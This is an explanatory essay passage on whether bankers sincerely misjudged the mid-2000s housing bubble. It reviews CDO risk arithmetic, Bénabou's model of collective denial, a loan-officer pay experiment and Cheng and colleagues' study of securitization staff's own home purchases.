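Now suppose the defaults share a cause. House prices have a 95 percent chance of holding up, in which case each mortgage has a 4 percent chance of default. They have a 5 percent chance of crashing everywhere, in which case each mortgage has a 24 percent chance of default. The average chance of default is still 5 percent, and the correlation between any two mortgages is only 0.04. A CDO then buys tranche 10 from 100 such pools and issues its own tranches in the same way.

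| Security | Fails if | Chance of failure if defaults are independent | Chance of failure with a possible crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 10 of a mortgage pool | 10 or more mortgages default | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Tranche 20 of a mortgage pool | 20 or more mortgages default | About 1 in 10 million | 4.3% |
| Tranche 10 of the CDO | 10 or more of its 100 holdings fail | 0.05% | 5.0% |

The risk of tranche 10 in a single pool only doubles. Tranche 20, which looked almost perfectly safe, now fails about one time in 23. The CDO is even worse, because almost all of its holdings fail in a crash. Even tranche 99 of the CDO would then pay nothing, while tranche 40 of an ordinary mortgage pool would almost certainly survive.

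Small errors in the default rate also grow with each layer. If defaults are independent but each mortgage has a 6 percent chance of default instead of 5 percent, tranche 10 of the pool fails 7.8 percent of the time. Tranche 10 of the CDO fails 25 percent of the time instead of 0.05 percent.

Actual losses followed the same pattern. According to Foote and colleagues, investors lost money on less than 10 percent of the AAA tranches created directly from mortgages in 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA tranches of that year's mortgage CDOs.

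Foote and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods of two groups of analysts. Mortgage analysts modeled individual loans, so they could work out how a nationwide fall in house prices would affect all of them. CDO analysts estimated the correlation between tranche defaults from past market prices, including the price of insurance against default on BBB tranches. Those prices came from years without a nationwide fall in house prices, and they implied that few tranches would default together.

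Both groups could work at the same bank. Mortgage analysts at UBS published research showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was issuing and buying CDOs made from such tranches. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have gone unheard or had too little reason to speak up. If so, it is too simple to say that the bank was mistaken, because some of its staff knew enough to correct the others.

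Investors were also paid little for the risk. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) liken many structured securities to economic catastrophe bonds, which default only when the economy is in severe trouble. They find that the structured securities yielded far less than other investments with similar payoffs. Yields would be low if buyers had overlooked the risk of a catastrophe, but they could also be low if fund managers cared only about earning slightly more than other AAA securities paid.

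On an earnings call in August 2007, Joseph Cassano, an executive at AIG's financial products business, said it was hard to "see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on its mortgage CDO transactions. Thirteen months later, AIG needed an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve. Cheng and colleagues quote Cassano's famous remark as anecdotal evidence of biased beliefs.

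The remark fits the view that bankers sincerely shared the market's optimism, but Cassano was speaking to investors and had an obvious reason to reassure them. It would be better evidence if he had said it privately to colleagues.

### What bank shareholders expected

Lucas's explanation, that investors saw the danger and accepted it, can be tested against the returns on bank shares. Investors normally expect a higher return for taking a risk they know about. If bank shareholders had understood the chance of a crash during credit booms, they would have paid less for bank shares and so earned higher returns on average.

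Baron and Xiong (2017) tested this in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, using data on 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They found that rapid growth in bank lending made a crash in bank shares more likely over the following one to three years. Average returns should have been higher to compensate shareholders for that risk, but they were lower. After lending growth above the 95th percentile, the predicted return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3 percent below that of a safe investment.

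A high tolerance for risk cannot easily explain that number, because someone who doesn't mind risk may accept a small reward for it but has no reason to accept a large expected loss. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic and neglected the risk of a crash. The estimate for the largest booms is less certain than the sample size suggests, because such booms are rare and often occur in several countries at once.

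The finding is stronger evidence that investors were mistaken than that bankers were. If shareholders overlooked the danger, a banker who saw it could have profited by selling them his overpriced shares. The finding also weakens the argument that an efficient market would have punished a bank for a reckless strategy. Determining whether bankers shared their shareholders' optimism requires evidence about the bankers themselves.

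### Could a careful observer have known better?

Bankers' optimism could be sincere and still unreasonable, because warning signs were available and some investors made money by acting on them. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no experience of mortgages, made $15 billion by buying insurance against defaults on subprime securities. Michael Burry, who had trained as a doctor, read the public documents that described the loans and made almost $1 billion for his fund with similar trades.

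House prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, then by over 7 percent a year for five years. Paulson concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to their trend. The growth rates alone imply a fall of roughly a quarter, but even that would have ruined many subprime securities.

The two men succeeded using information that anyone could get, which counts against both the idea that insiders had a special advantage and the idea that nobody could have known. But a few winners cannot show how obvious the crash was, because investors who bet just as confidently against other markets and lost are much less famous. Economists who studied house prices at the time also disagreed with one another. Gerardi and colleagues cite two studies from 2004 and 2005 that found prices reasonable, and others that found them too high.

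A careful observer could have used the data to estimate how many foreclosures a fall in house prices would cause, though predicting the fall itself was hard. Gerardi and colleagues built a model using only Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, when house prices were rising, and then gave it the actual price changes that followed. It accounted for about 85 percent of the foreclosures among subprime buyers of 2004 and 63 percent among those of 2005.

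Bankers may also have been partly unlucky. An event with a 5 percent chance still happens one time in twenty, so a single crash cannot prove that a 5 percent forecast was unreasonable. The crash is still useful evidence about forecasts. If one forecaster had put the chance of a crash at 5 percent and another at 25 percent, the crash makes the second five times as credible relative to the first as before.

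In *The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight*, Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade study house prices through 2019, by which time they had rebounded both nationally and across cities. They estimate how much prices should have grown in each city given its incomes, its attractions and how easily builders could add homes. Cities with higher estimated growth had larger booms, deeper busts and stronger recoveries. Optimism about housing therefore had a real basis, and some of the people who predicted high prices had expected them too soon.

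But this does not make the crash pure bad luck. In their model, people see a real improvement in the housing market and overreact to it, much as Gennaioli and Shleifer describe. When expectations come back down, foreclosures push prices below their long-run level before they recover. Bankers could thus have correctly predicted long-run prices while badly misjudging the path to them. The path mattered more for a bank that borrowed overnight and had little equity, because it could fail in the crash, as Lehman Brothers did, and a recovery ten years later would not help it.

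### What a sincere banker would have done

If bankers shared the general optimism, they would have bought homes much as other people with similar incomes did. They would have kept shares in their employers or sold them for everyday reasons, such as paying taxes or diversifying their savings. Mortgage specialists would have fared no better than colleagues who knew nothing about mortgages. Unusually heavy share sales just before the crash would count against this view.

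The home purchases that Cheng and colleagues studied broadly fit this prediction. A post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Further evidence that the housing crisis was about screwy beliefs, not moral hazard*, treats their study as evidence that the crisis came from mistaken beliefs rather than moral hazard, the tendency to take risks when someone else bears the losses. The study does not require choosing between the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues point out that the two can reinforce each other, since a lender with little reason to check borrowers will check them even less if he expects rising prices to cover any default.

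The shared-error view is weaker if bankers were more optimistic than comparable people outside the mortgage business, because an error that everyone shared cannot explain the difference. Something about the bankers' work, such as wishful thinking or groupthink, would have to explain it.

Sincere optimism would also change which reforms are likely to work. After the crisis, Congress required lenders to keep 5 percent of the risk on certain mortgages to give them a reason to be careful. Foote and colleagues estimate that a 5 percent share of all subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007 would have cost lenders about $14 billion. Eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages even without the rule. People who expect house prices to rise are happy to keep some of the risk, so Foote and colleagues would rather make sure that banks and borrowers can survive a 20 percent fall.

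Sincere optimism doesn't excuse the bankers, because investors and employers paid them to judge these risks, and some knew how little they could learn from their data. In June 2005, analysts at one bank warned that their loss model rested on data with no meaningful price declines. An honest belief that disaster is unlikely also doesn't entitle a bank to run a 5 percent risk of ruin at its creditors' expense. And a banker who overstates a borrower's income deceives the investor who buys the loan, even if he sincerely expects the house to gain value.

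## The view that pay and surroundings shaped what bankers believed

On the motivated-belief view, a banker can honestly expect house prices to hold up, and expect it partly because his income depends on it.

Pay can influence people's beliefs by affecting what they choose to read, whom they ask and how hard they examine an unwelcome result. They cannot believe something simply because it would pay. Suppose a manager checks her loss model twice when it predicts losses and only once when it predicts profits. She will find more of the errors that overstate losses than of those that understate them, so over time she will become too optimistic without lying to anyone.

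Experiments have found biases of this kind. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes one by Mayraz, who assigned people to be future buyers or sellers and rewarded them for predicting the price accurately. Their predictions still depended on whether they would gain from a high or a low price. In another experiment, Eil and Rao told people how they ranked in intelligence and looks. Participants adjusted their beliefs by roughly the right amount after good news but too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so unrelated to participants' own qualities.

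Choi and Lou found similar behavior among professionals. Mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a year of good results but did not become more cautious after a bad one.

Another source of self-deception is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of knowing something that clashes with one's past actions or self-image. Cheng and colleagues cite the economist Nicholas Barberis, who suggested in 2013 that it may have worsened wishful thinking in finance. A manager who considers herself honest and competent cannot undo years of selling subprime securities, but she can ease her discomfort by deciding that the securities are sound. Selling all her shares in the bank would weaken her hope for a high share price, but dissonance could still affect her.

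### Why denial can spread among colleagues

Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a model in which wishful thinking can spread from one person to another. This could explain why a whole firm would ignore the same warning, which individual wishful thinking does not.

In the model, a group works on a joint project, such as expanding a bank's subprime business. Everyone sees the same news about it, which is good with probability *q*. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or puts it out of mind. Each then decides whether to continue, at a personal cost *c*. Continuing eventually yields θ_H if the news was good and θ_L if it was bad. Each person's result depends on their own decision with weight α and on their colleagues' average decision with weight 1 − α.

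People in the model also enjoy expecting a good result and dread a bad one while they wait, and *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them. Someone who ignores bad news feels hopeful for a while but continues with a project he should have dropped.

Suppose the news is good 90 percent of the time, the project yields 2 after good news and loses 4 after bad news, α is 0.2, *c* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. For simplicity, ignoring the news does not in itself lower anyone's payoff, and people do not discount the future. The table shows one person's payoff after bad news.

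| | Colleagues accept the bad news | Colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **He accepts it:** cost of continuing | 0 | 0 |
| Feelings while waiting | 0 | −0.96 |
| Final result | 0 | −3.20 |
| Total | 0 | −4.16 |
| **He ignores it:** cost of continuing | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Feelings while waiting | +0.60 | +0.42 |
| Final result | −0.80 | −4.00 |
| Total | −0.40 | −3.78 |

Ignoring the news leaves him 0.40 worse off among realistic colleagues, so he accepts it, but 0.38 better off among colleagues who ignore it. In both cases, the cost of continuing and the extra loss at the end add up to 1.00. The emotional benefit of ignoring the news is 0.60 among realists but 1.38 among deniers, because a realist surrounded by deniers has to live with the prospect of a large loss that he cannot prevent.

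The pleasure of hope is smaller in a group that habitually ignores bad news, at 0.42 instead of 0.60. Its members know this habit of theirs, so they never fully trust their memory that the news was good. For denial to be contagious, the extra dread that colleagues cause must outweigh this loss of trust:

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 3.2. When the condition holds, two otherwise identical groups can respond to the same news in opposite ways, and no member of either group has a reason to change. Here, that happens when *s* is between about 0.22 and 0.50. People with weaker feelings about the future always accept the news, and people with stronger ones always ignore it.

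If the whole group faces the news, each member ends with 0 instead of −3.78, but a single realist in a group of deniers cannot bring about that result.

Senior people have more influence on whether a group faces bad news or denies it. If staff could lose their jobs because of their manager's mistake, while their own mistakes hardly affect her, her denial makes the truth much more frightening for them. Bénabou shows that under these conditions staff tend to adopt their manager's attitude to bad news, whether that is realism or denial.

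### When people face the bad news

Denial spreads only when it harms other people. If the project still helped the group after bad news, a colleague's optimism would make the news less painful. Bénabou gives the example of ordinary mortgage lending that stays profitable in a mild recession. Suppose θ_L is a gain of 0.5 instead of a loss of 4. The benefit of ignoring the news then falls from 0.50 among realists to about 0.34 among deniers, so one person's denial makes others less likely to deny the news.

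Denial is also harder to sustain when people bear more of the consequences of their own mistakes. With the original numbers, denial stops being self-sustaining once a person's own decision accounts for more than about 27 percent of his result. Someone working alone would lose 3.60 by ignoring the news and would have no colleagues' decisions to fear.

The effect of worse news on denial depends on how strongly people feel about the future (*s*). If *s* were 0.23, a group in denial would accept the bad news once the loss exceeded about 5.5, but if *s* were 0.3, a somewhat larger loss would make denial slightly more attractive.

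The model points to a problem with reforms that make bankers hold their shares for longer. A mid-level manager at a large bank has little influence on its share price, so locked-in shares mainly tie her wealth to other people's decisions. This gives her a reason to avoid the truth about the bank as well as a reason to want it. Bénabou argues that collective denial is more likely when people cannot easily leave, for example because of company pension plans or their professional reputations. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never moved their money, although they could have at nearly any point before the company failed.

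Bénabou extends the argument to markets for assets that are hard to sell quickly. Suppose a bank is stuck with 100 mortgage securities and is considering buying 5 more. In a bad market, each will be worth 60 if everyone stops investing, but only 50 if everyone keeps investing. Other investors' denial therefore adds 50 to the loss on the new securities, which is a reason to stop buying. It also adds 1,000 to the loss on the old ones. The bank's managers must face that loss as soon as they admit that the market is bad, so the more securities they have already bought, the harder it is for them to admit it.

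Bénabou's model differs from two common explanations of group error. In models of herding, people copy others who may know something they don't, while in Bénabou's model everyone has the same information. The other explanation is that people conform because they fear the boss. In that case, Bénabou argues, their real beliefs should show in what they do in private, and a boss should welcome a confidential warning. He points to Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, whose warnings to its chairman, Alan Greenspan, went unheeded.

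Bénabou's model also suggests why colleagues may have ignored the UBS analysts who saw the danger in BBB tranches. People may refuse to listen to a warning that takes away their hope and may come too late to save their investment. Bénabou therefore recommends that organizations set up protections for dissenters before anyone has bad news to report.

Bénabou's model is weak as an account of 2008 because it can fit a bank that saw the danger as easily as one that didn't. Nobody measured how much bankers' feelings about the future mattered to them, and Bénabou acknowledged that his evidence on whole firms came from case studies and official investigations. He shows that pay and colleagues could have distorted bankers' beliefs, but finding out whether pay does so requires changing people's pay.

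### What happened when researchers changed loan officers' pay

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, studied more than 200 loan officers from commercial banks in India. The typical participant was 35 years old and had worked in banking for ten years.

The officers judged real applications that a large lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The applications were for unsecured loans of about $3,000 to $10,000 to small businesses that had not borrowed from this lender before. In each session an officer reviewed six files: four loans that had performed, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had rejected. The officers did not know this mix and saw only the information available when the borrower applied, including accounts, reports of visits to the business and home, and often a credit report.

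The researchers assigned a pay scheme at random for each session, so the same officer could work under different schemes. They compared three main ones:

- Low-powered pay gave the officer 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted and 10 rupees for declining an application.
- High-powered pay rewarded the officer for approving loans that performed and imposed a penalty for approving loans that defaulted.
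- An origination bonus rewarded the officer for every loan approved, whether or not the borrower repaid.

Under low-powered pay, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of performing. With an origination bonus, the same officer would approve every loan without reading the files. The researchers set average earnings at about one and a half times the typical participant's hourly wage of $2.50, so the sums were small but worth having.

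Officers on the origination bonus approved more loans, but the loans were of lower quality on average. Profit per loan fell by up to 5 percent of the median loan size, or roughly $320. The officers still rejected some applications, which Cole and colleagues interpret as a sign that they cared about their careers or reputations.

Tying pay strongly to performance made loan officers examine files more carefully and catch more of the bad loans. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5 percent of the median loan size, or roughly $220, while the number of loans fell only slightly.

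When the researchers delayed payment by three months, the officers' screening effort fell by 5 to 14 percent. The delay also reduced the damage from the origination bonus. In other sessions, the researchers gave officers 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. Those officers screened more carefully and lent more cautiously, but profits changed only moderately.

These results show that pay affects decisions, which the incentives view already predicts. The evidence on beliefs comes from the officers' risk ratings. They scored each applicant on 15 criteria, which produced a rating from 0 to 100. The rating did not affect their pay or commit them to a decision, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions would never review it. An officer who thought a loan was bad could therefore approve it for the bonus and still rate it honestly.

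When their pay rewarded volume, the officers inflated their ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves an average loan to about the 62nd percentile. The ratings continued to predict default under every pay scheme, so the officers could still tell better loans from worse ones.

Loan officers on a volume bonus would approve worse loans and rate them as safer, so senior managers who looked only at the ratings might think the bank's lending had become less risky.

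Some of the officers also took personality tests. Cole and colleagues found that the response to pay did not vary with optimism, overconfidence or aversion to risk, which suggests that the effect did not come from a few unusually optimistic people.

It is less clear that the officers believed their own ratings. In a July 2012 draft, Cole and colleagues wrote that incentive contracts "distort judgment and beliefs", but in the version accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, they referred to the assessment of credit risk instead. An officer who had decided to approve a loan might have raised its score to make the file look consistent, as he would at work. Officers on a volume bonus also put less effort into screening, so they may have missed some of the warning signs. Rewarding accurate ratings would have helped to rule out the first explanation, and requiring every officer to read the whole file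 would have helped to rule out the second.

The experiment is still the most direct test of whether pay affects bankers' judgment, because the researchers randomly assigned pay to experienced officers. It may understate the effect of a Wall Street bonus, which is a much stronger temptation than a few extra rupees for an hour's work. But the officers were judging individual borrowers, not house prices across a whole country.

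### How optimists could have risen to the top

Promotions could also fill a bank's senior jobs with optimists without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of its junior managers are naturally optimistic about housing and half are cautious. During a boom the optimists lend more and earn more, so in each round of promotions an optimist has a 60 percent chance of moving up and a cautious manager has a 40 percent chance. After three rounds, optimists hold 77 percent of the senior jobs.

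In this example, pay and promotion determine who is in charge but do not change what any individual believes. From outside, the bank would look much the same as one where bonuses had made everybody more optimistic. Optimists are also more likely to keep their shares and grow rich while the price is rising, which may add to their influence.

Studies of bank chief executives fit this explanation. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis*, studied a period that included the Russian crisis of 1998 and the crisis of 2007–2009. Banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to loosen lending standards and increase their leverage before a crisis. During the crisis years, their loan defaults generally rose more and their profits and share returns generally fell more. They were also more likely to fail or to replace their chief executive.

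The same pattern appeared in two crises with different causes, which is some evidence that a lasting trait of the executives mattered, and not only the mood of the housing boom. Lai, Liu and Wang (2023) also found, in *Déjà Vu*, that in the years after 2009 banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to approve mortgages for risky borrowers, even though the danger of such lending was by then well known.

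However, Ho and colleagues inferred executives' overconfidence from their stock options, according to a summary by Lin (2016), one of the researchers. They did not ask the executives what they expected. An executive whose options have become very profitable can use them and sell the shares. A cautious adviser would tell him to do so, because much of his wealth and future income already depend on the bank. If he waits, researchers conclude that he expects the price to rise further.

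He could be waiting for other reasons, such as loyalty, fear that a sale would alarm investors, or having enough money elsewhere not to mind the risk. He may also be right about the bank's prospects. *It Is Not Optimism When You Know You Are Right*, which studies how this kind of optimism changes from year to year, attributes a significant part of it to rational reactions to short-term conditions.

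A boom can also distort the measure. Options become valuable when the share price has risen a lot, and the shares of banks that lent aggressively may well have risen most before the crash. Their chief executives would then have had more chances to look overconfident than those at slower-growing banks. Keeping the options also gave them an incentive to take risks, whatever they believed.

In *Managerial Beliefs and Banking Behavior*, Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2023) measured bank managers' optimism by provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. They found that when managers became more optimistic by this measure, their banks expanded lending, increased leverage and held riskier portfolios. They also concluded that optimism was widespread before the crisis. Provisions avoid the problems with stock options as a measure of beliefs, but a low provision increases that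 year's profit, so a manager might choose one to increase his bonus.

Ma, Paligorova and Peydró (2021), in *Expectations and Bank Lending*, came closer to observing beliefs directly. They collected the economic projections that banks report each year for every American metropolitan area, in both a normal and a bad scenario. Banks' expectations differed substantially at the same point in time. That variation is hard to explain if all bankers share the same mistake, but it does not show whether pay, personality or experience made one bank more optimistic than another.

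### How to tell the explanations apart

Innocent error, motivated belief and selection could each explain why a banker was sincerely too optimistic about housing. They make different predictions about what happens when a banker's pay, job or information changes.

| What changes | Innocent error | Motivated belief | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's pay, at random | Forecasts stay the same | Forecasts move towards what pays | Forecasts stay the same |
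| A person joins a mortgage desk | No more optimistic than outsiders, before or after | Becomes more optimistic after joining | Was already more optimistic |
| Bad news about housing arrives | People with and without a stake respond alike | People with a large stake respond least | Natural optimists respond least, whatever their stake |

The experiment with the Indian loan officers is a test of the first kind, and its results favor motivated belief if the ratings reflect what the officers thought. The same officers worked under different schemes, so selection cannot explain why the ratings changed.

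Evidence of the second kind is harder to interpret, because a new job changes what people see as well as what they earn. Carvalho, Gao and Ma (2022) found in *Loan Spreads and Credit Cycles* that lenders' recent personal experiences affected the interest they charged, but only when the borrower owned real estate and property values were especially uncertain. They conclude that experience shapes even sophisticated lenders' beliefs about property. A manager who spent 2002 to 2005 watching mortgages perform well could therefore have become more optimistic than her friends outside finance, even without a bonus.

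A bank's confidential records could provide a better test. When a manager's restricted shares vest, she can sell them, but she learns nothing new about housing. Researchers could compare her private forecasts just before and after each vesting date. If she became more pessimistic once she could sell, innocent error and selection would not explain the change. If her forecasts stayed the same, cognitive dissonance could still be influencing them, because selling her shares would not undo the deals she had already made.

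## What securitization staff did with their own homes

Managers who knew that a housing crash was near had good reason to sell their own homes, or at least to stop buying. Cheng and colleagues tested whether securitization agents were fully aware of the coming crash by examining public records of the homes that 400 of them owned between 2000 and 2010. On average, the agents did not sell early or hold back from buying. In 2005, near the top of the market, they bought second homes and moved to more expensive homes at a higher rate than stock analysts did.

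It is fairly clear that the agents were no more cautious than other well-paid people. The evidence that they were more aggressive is weaker, because it depends on the choice of comparison group and years, and on a fairly small number of purchases.

### How the researchers chose and traced 1,200 people

Cheng and colleagues chose mid-level managers because they made many of the important decisions and knew the mortgage market firsthand. The emails mocking mortgage securities as garbage that emerged in later lawsuits came from people who worked on CDOs, and rarely from top executives.

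Cheng and colleagues drew their sample of securitization staff from the registration list for the American Securitization Forum's conference, which opened in Las Vegas on January 29, 2006. The forum was the industry's main trade group, and 1,760 people had registered. The researchers drew 613 names to get 400 people they could use. Of the 213 they excluded, 94 worked on loans other than mortgages, such as credit card debt, 79 did not appear in the property records or shared a name with too many other people, and 40 lived abroad or were not mid-level managers.

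The sample leans towards firms at the center of the crisis because the researchers drew extra names from 17 of them, including Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and AIG. The agents worked for 176 firms, with 239 agents on the buy side and 161 on the sell side.

The property records came from LexisNexis, which compiles deeds, tax assessments and mortgage filings. Cheng and colleagues also counted homes owned by an agent's spouse or family trust. They kept the 58 agents who had never owned a home, which let them count decisions not to buy as well as purchases.

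The first comparison group was 400 equity analysts, who study companies' shares for investors. They covered large American companies other than homebuilders. Many worked for the same kinds of firm as the agents, faced similar career risks and, like them, earned more during the boom than before, but their jobs gave them no special knowledge of mortgages.

The second group was 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The researchers matched each lawyer to a securitization agent by location and age, to within five years. The lawyers served as a sample of prosperous people outside finance.

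Neither the analysts nor the lawyers are a perfect match for the securitization agents. The analysts bought more expensive homes than the agents, averaging $1.03 million compared with $762,000, and owned more of their property around New York. The study excluded only analysts who covered homebuilders, so some of the others may have covered banks and learned about mortgages that way. If those analysts became cautious, the agents would look more aggressive by comparison. The lawyers had much lower incomes than the agents, and their pay did not boom.

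### Four signs of awareness

Full awareness could have shown up in the agents' behavior in four ways:

- **Timing:** they would have sold homes, or moved to cheaper ones, more often than the other groups in 2004–2006.
- **Caution:** they would have bought fewer second homes and traded up less often in those years.
- **Performance:** their purchases and sales would have turned out better, compared with simply keeping the homes they started with.
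- **Conservative spending:** they would have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, because a housing crash would also end their bonuses.

The timing test is the most demanding, because moving a family is expensive and someone can be sure that prices will fall without knowing when. Not buying a second house is much easier, so the caution test is more informative.

Cheng and colleagues counted a purchase as a second home if a homeowner added it to the homes she already had. If she sold one home and bought a more expensive one within six months, they counted it as trading up. They left first homes out of the main test because people often buy those when they start a family, whatever they expect prices to do. Securitization agents who did not own a home were no slower to buy one than analysts who did not own one.

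For each year, the researchers divided the number of purchases by the number of people who could have made one, so a rate of 0.10 means ten purchases for every hundred homeowners.

### The agents did not sell early

In 2005, the 290 agents who owned homes sold about 7 without replacing them, compared with about 12 for the 270 analysts who owned homes and about 19 for the 316 lawyers who did. After adjusting for age and for owning more than one home, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between agents and analysts in any year from 2004 to 2006. The clearest difference between agents and lawyers was in 2005, when the agents sold less often, but that could easily be chance.

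The agents' resales also do not fit a strategy of buying early in the boom and selling near the top. According to an appendix by Cheng and colleagues, by the end of 2006 the agents had sold only about 3 percent of the homes they bought in 2004–2006, compared with about 9 percent for the analysts and about 10 percent for the lawyers.

Securitization agents sold their homes somewhat more often than the other groups in 2007 and 2008, but by then home prices had passed their peak and many people in finance were losing their jobs.

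### They kept buying during the boom

The table shows how often homeowners in each group bought a second home or traded up. The last two columns adjust for age and for owning more than one home. An asterisk marks a gap that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the groups behaved alike.

| Year | Agents | Analysts | Lawyers | Agents' adjusted gap with analysts | Agents' adjusted gap with lawyers |
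|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.072 | +0.065* | +0.047* |
| 2003 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.093 | +0.024 | −0.008 |
| 2004 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.054 | +0.034 | +0.035 |
| 2005 | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.082 | +0.068* | +0.037 |
| 2006 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.062 | +0.029 | +0.002 |
| 2007 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.048 | +0.037 | +0.031 |

The agents made about 35 such purchases in 2005. At the analysts' rate they would have made about 20, so the study's best-known result depends on roughly 15 extra purchases. The unadjusted gap between the two groups' rates is 0.051, which would arise by chance slightly more than one time in 20. After adjustment the gap is 0.068, which would arise by chance about one time in 300.

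The 2005 gap between the agents and the lawyers was not significant on its own. When Cheng and colleagues combined 2004 and 2005 to compare more purchases, the agents bought significantly more often than both groups. An agent who had become alarmed about housing should have bought less often, and the two-year figures are precise enough to make it very unlikely that the average agent did.

It is harder to tell whether the agents were unusually optimistic, because they also bought much more often than the analysts in 2002, well before the years the researchers call the bubble. They may have been keener on property throughout, for reasons unrelated to what they expected in 2005.

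From 2000 to 2010, the agents bought 117 second homes, while the analysts and lawyers each bought 121. But the agents traded up 101 times, compared with 58 times for the analysts and 63 for the lawyers. Buying a larger family home is a weaker sign of optimism than buying an extra house, because the buyer may mainly want to live in it. Even so, a buyer who expected a crash could have waited two years and paid less.

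Differences between employers could also explain some of the gap. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared 78 agents and 136 analysts who worked at the same 19 firms. The agents bought significantly more often than the analysts in 2002–2003 and in 2006–2007, but the gap in 2004–2005 shrank to 0.025 and was not significant. The sample is too small to show that the gap disappears among colleagues, but the evidence for extra optimism at the height of the boom is weak.

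House prices rose much more in Southern California than around New York, so agents who recognized the bubble should have been especially careful in Southern California. But in 2004–2005 the agents' gap with the analysts was 0.218 there and 0.055 in the New York area. In a joint estimate of both regions, the gap was 0.113 larger in Southern California, a significant difference.

This counts against awareness, but the number is unreliable because the Southern California comparison has only 52 people, and the analysts owned only about 28 properties there over the whole decade. Agents did not buy significantly more often than lawyers in either region. In a simpler check that left out the analysts, agents in Southern California bought second homes significantly more often than agents in New York, but the difference was no longer significant once trade-ups were included.

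### What their trading cost them

The third test was whether buying and selling homes left the agents better or worse off. Cheng and colleagues built a performance index that compares each person's trades with making no trades.

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" measures how each person's home trades affected their returns from the beginning of 2000 to the end of 2010. The calculation starts with the homes the person owned at the beginning of 2000 and updates their values every quarter using local price indices, by zip code where possible. It also gives the person enough imaginary cash to pay for every later purchase in full, and this cash earns the interest rate on short-term government debt. Buying a home moves money from cash into housing, and selling one moves it back. The performance index is the return on this whole portfolio by the end of 2010, minus the return if the person had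 never traded.

Suppose a homeowner starts with a $300,000 house and $500,000 in cash that earns no interest. House prices double by 2006 and then fall by 30 percent. If she never trades, she ends with a $420,000 house and her $500,000, a gain of 15 percent. If she instead spends the cash on a second house at the peak, that house ends up worth $350,000 and her portfolio falls to $770,000, a loss of almost 4 percent. Her performance index is the difference between the two returns, about −19 percentage points, even though her first house gained value.

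All three groups would have done better by never trading. The average index was −3.8 percent for the agents and −2.0 percent for both the analysts and the lawyers. These averages give more weight to people with larger starting portfolios. The next table compares the groups after adjusting for age, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published test statistics. The last column shows the results when Cheng and colleagues gave every home the same starting value, so that expensive homes did not dominate.

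| Comparison | Gap in the index, in percentage points | Likely range | Gap if all homes start at the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compared with analysts | −2.7* | −5.1 to −0.3 | −2.5* |
| Agents compared with lawyers | −1.8 | −5.3 to +1.7 | −0.7 |
| Sell-side compared with buy-side agents | −6.0* | −10.8 to −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Agents at the worst-hit firms compared with the best | −6.7* | −12.4 to −1.0 | −4.8 |

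The agents' average starting portfolio was about $1.08 million, so a 2.7-point gap is roughly $30,000. The imaginary cash in the portfolios makes the gap look smaller than it would have been for someone who bought with a mortgage. When the researchers halved the starting portfolios, the same losses came to 5.5 points.

Comparing the sell side with the buy side helps test the claim that banks knowingly sold bad securities. If sell-side agents knew that mortgage securities were worse than their ratings, they might also have seen trouble coming for housing before their customers did. But they did worse with their own homes than buy-side agents did. The gap falls to 1.8 points and is no longer significant when all homes start at the same value, which suggests that it came largely from expensive homes. The comparison is good evidence that sell-side agents had no advantage in housing, but not that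 they were much more mistaken than their customers.

Cheng and colleagues also ranked the publicly traded employers by their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Lehman Brothers and Countrywide were among the worst, and Wells Fargo and BlackRock were among the best. Agents at the firms with the worst returns did worse with their own homes. This fits the idea that firms got into trouble because their staff misjudged housing, though the comparison covers only 103 people at the worst firms and 77 at the best.

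The index measures how well people timed their trades, whatever their reasons. Someone who used her first large bonus to buy a house in 2005 would score badly, even if she hadn't thought about where prices were heading. The researchers therefore also needed to compare people's spending with their income.

### Did they spend as if the bonuses would last?

A securitization employee who foresaw the crash would have known that her job and bonus were at risk. She might still have bought a house, but she should have chosen a cheaper one relative to her current income.

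Cheng and colleagues matched home purchases to the incomes buyers reported on their mortgage applications. Average income among agents who bought homes rose 37 percent, from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. Among analysts it rose 16 percent, from $360,000 to $418,000, and among lawyers it barely changed. These figures probably understate total pay, because applications often left out stock options and other pay that was not yet taxable.

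The average agent's purchase cost 3.2 times her income before 2004 and 3.4 times during the boom. The ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.1 for the analysts and from 2.9 to 3.3 for the lawyers. So the agents did not become noticeably more careful than the other groups as their incomes rose.

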